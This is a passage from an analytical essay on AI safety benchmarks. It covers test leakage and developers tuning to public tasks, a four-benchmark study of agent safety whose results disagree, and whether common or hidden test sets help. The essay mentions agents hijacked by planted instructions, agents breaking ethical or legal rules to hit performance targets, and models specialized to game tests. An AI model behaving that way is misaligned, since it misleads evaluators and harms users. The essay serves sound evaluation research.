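| 1 | σ | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | σ ÷ 2 | 9% | 34% |
| 16 | σ ÷ 4 | 29% | 68% |

The limit on the loss is 4B times the leakage, so when leakage is above 25%, the limit exceeds B, the largest possible loss, and no longer restricts anything. Halving the noise makes the tasks leak about four times as fast at first.

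An evaluator can counter the leakage by adding the kinds of task it has been missing, which it might find through reports of real incidents or coverage audits. In simulations with tasks from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, the harm from specialization kept growing when the evaluator never updated its tasks, but rose and then fell when it did. The results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and updated slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks already operate. The simulated developers were mathematical models and the tasks weren't about safety, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

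Secrecy also makes a test harder to check. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. Adding tasks can be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers were producing hundreds a year.

### Several unlike benchmarks

Random draws from one evaluator's collection can't reveal a harm that the collection leaves out, so the remaining option is to use tests built by different people in different ways. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* provides a trial of this, in which the researchers ran 12 models on four benchmarks. Two of these, AgentHarm and InjecAgent, were also in the audit that included R-Judge. AgentDojo, like InjecAgent, tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to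 meet a performance target. These are some of the rates of unsafe behavior:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Kendall's W, a measure of overall agreement, is 1 when all the benchmarks rank the models identically and averages 0.25 when four rankings are random. The reported value was 0.10, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

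Some of the disagreement is more than noise. Grok's rate on AgentHarm has a margin of error of 60% to 84%, far above GPT-5.4's 1% to 13%. AgentDojo's results are also repeatable, since four of its five simulated workplaces ranked the models in much the same order. But many of the other differences in rank mean little. Ten of the 12 models scored zero on InjecAgent, which had only 50 cases, and on AgentHarm the gap between 4% and 12% is only four cases.

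A third possibility is that one of the scales is reversed. The researchers calculated AgentDojo's attack success rate as one minus the benchmark's "security" score. If that score already counted successful attacks, the models with rates of 100% would be the most resistant. Nothing in the study proves this mistake, and the researchers explain the high rates by saying that capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. However, three leading models had rates of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. The results from AgentDojo's workplaces agree with each other, but they would agree equally well on a reversed scale.

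Recalculating Kendall's W from the published rates, with tied ranks averaged, gives about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises it to 0.56, which random rankings would reach only about once in 70 tries. Until someone checks which way the AgentDojo scale runs, the study is weak evidence that dissimilar benchmarks contradict one another.

Even benchmarks that give different results can miss the same problems. If four tests each missed half of all harms, independently, only one harm in 16 would escape all four. But 34 of the 40 agent benchmarks in the same study run in simplified simulated environments, and none was designed mainly to test whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords its instructions. Adding more tests of the same kind would hardly reduce those gaps. A few tests that differ in language, realism and who built them would help a regulator more.

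It would also have to require all of the tests. Letting each company choose its tests would make the problem worse, because the choice of benchmark can make almost any developer look good. Requiring several gives safe models more chances to fail by bad luck. With four tests like the 400-prompt one, a safe model would fail at least one about 3% of the time.

### Whether a new common test restarts the process

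Buyers find it harder to compare models when developers use different benchmarks. If one company reports AgentHarm and another reports ODCV-Bench, nobody can tell which has the safer model. The agent study therefore recommends a common set of 8 to 10 benchmarks that covers every category of risk. That would make models comparable again, but it would also give every developer the same targets again.

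A test set can allow comparison without being public or permanent. An evaluator could give all the developers the same hidden tasks in each round and draw new ones for the next. Buyers could compare companies within a round, but would find it harder to tell whether the industry had improved since the last one. Keeping a few tasks the same every time would help with that, but developers could tune to those few.

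A new benchmark restarts the process, though usually from a better position. Developers' knowledge of the old items becomes less useful, and any advantage from luck has to build up again. For cars other than plug-in hybrids, Europe's new laboratory cycle removed most of the gap between official and road emissions, and little of it had returned five years later. But if the same designers write the new benchmark with the same habits, such as using only English and single exchanges, it will have the same blind spots.

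The improvement will last longer if evaluators can replace tasks faster than developers adapt to them. AI companies may adapt much faster than carmakers did. The best score on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, for example, more than tripled in eight months. Some of that was real progress, but a safety test left unchanged for five years would give developers far longer to learn its weaknesses.
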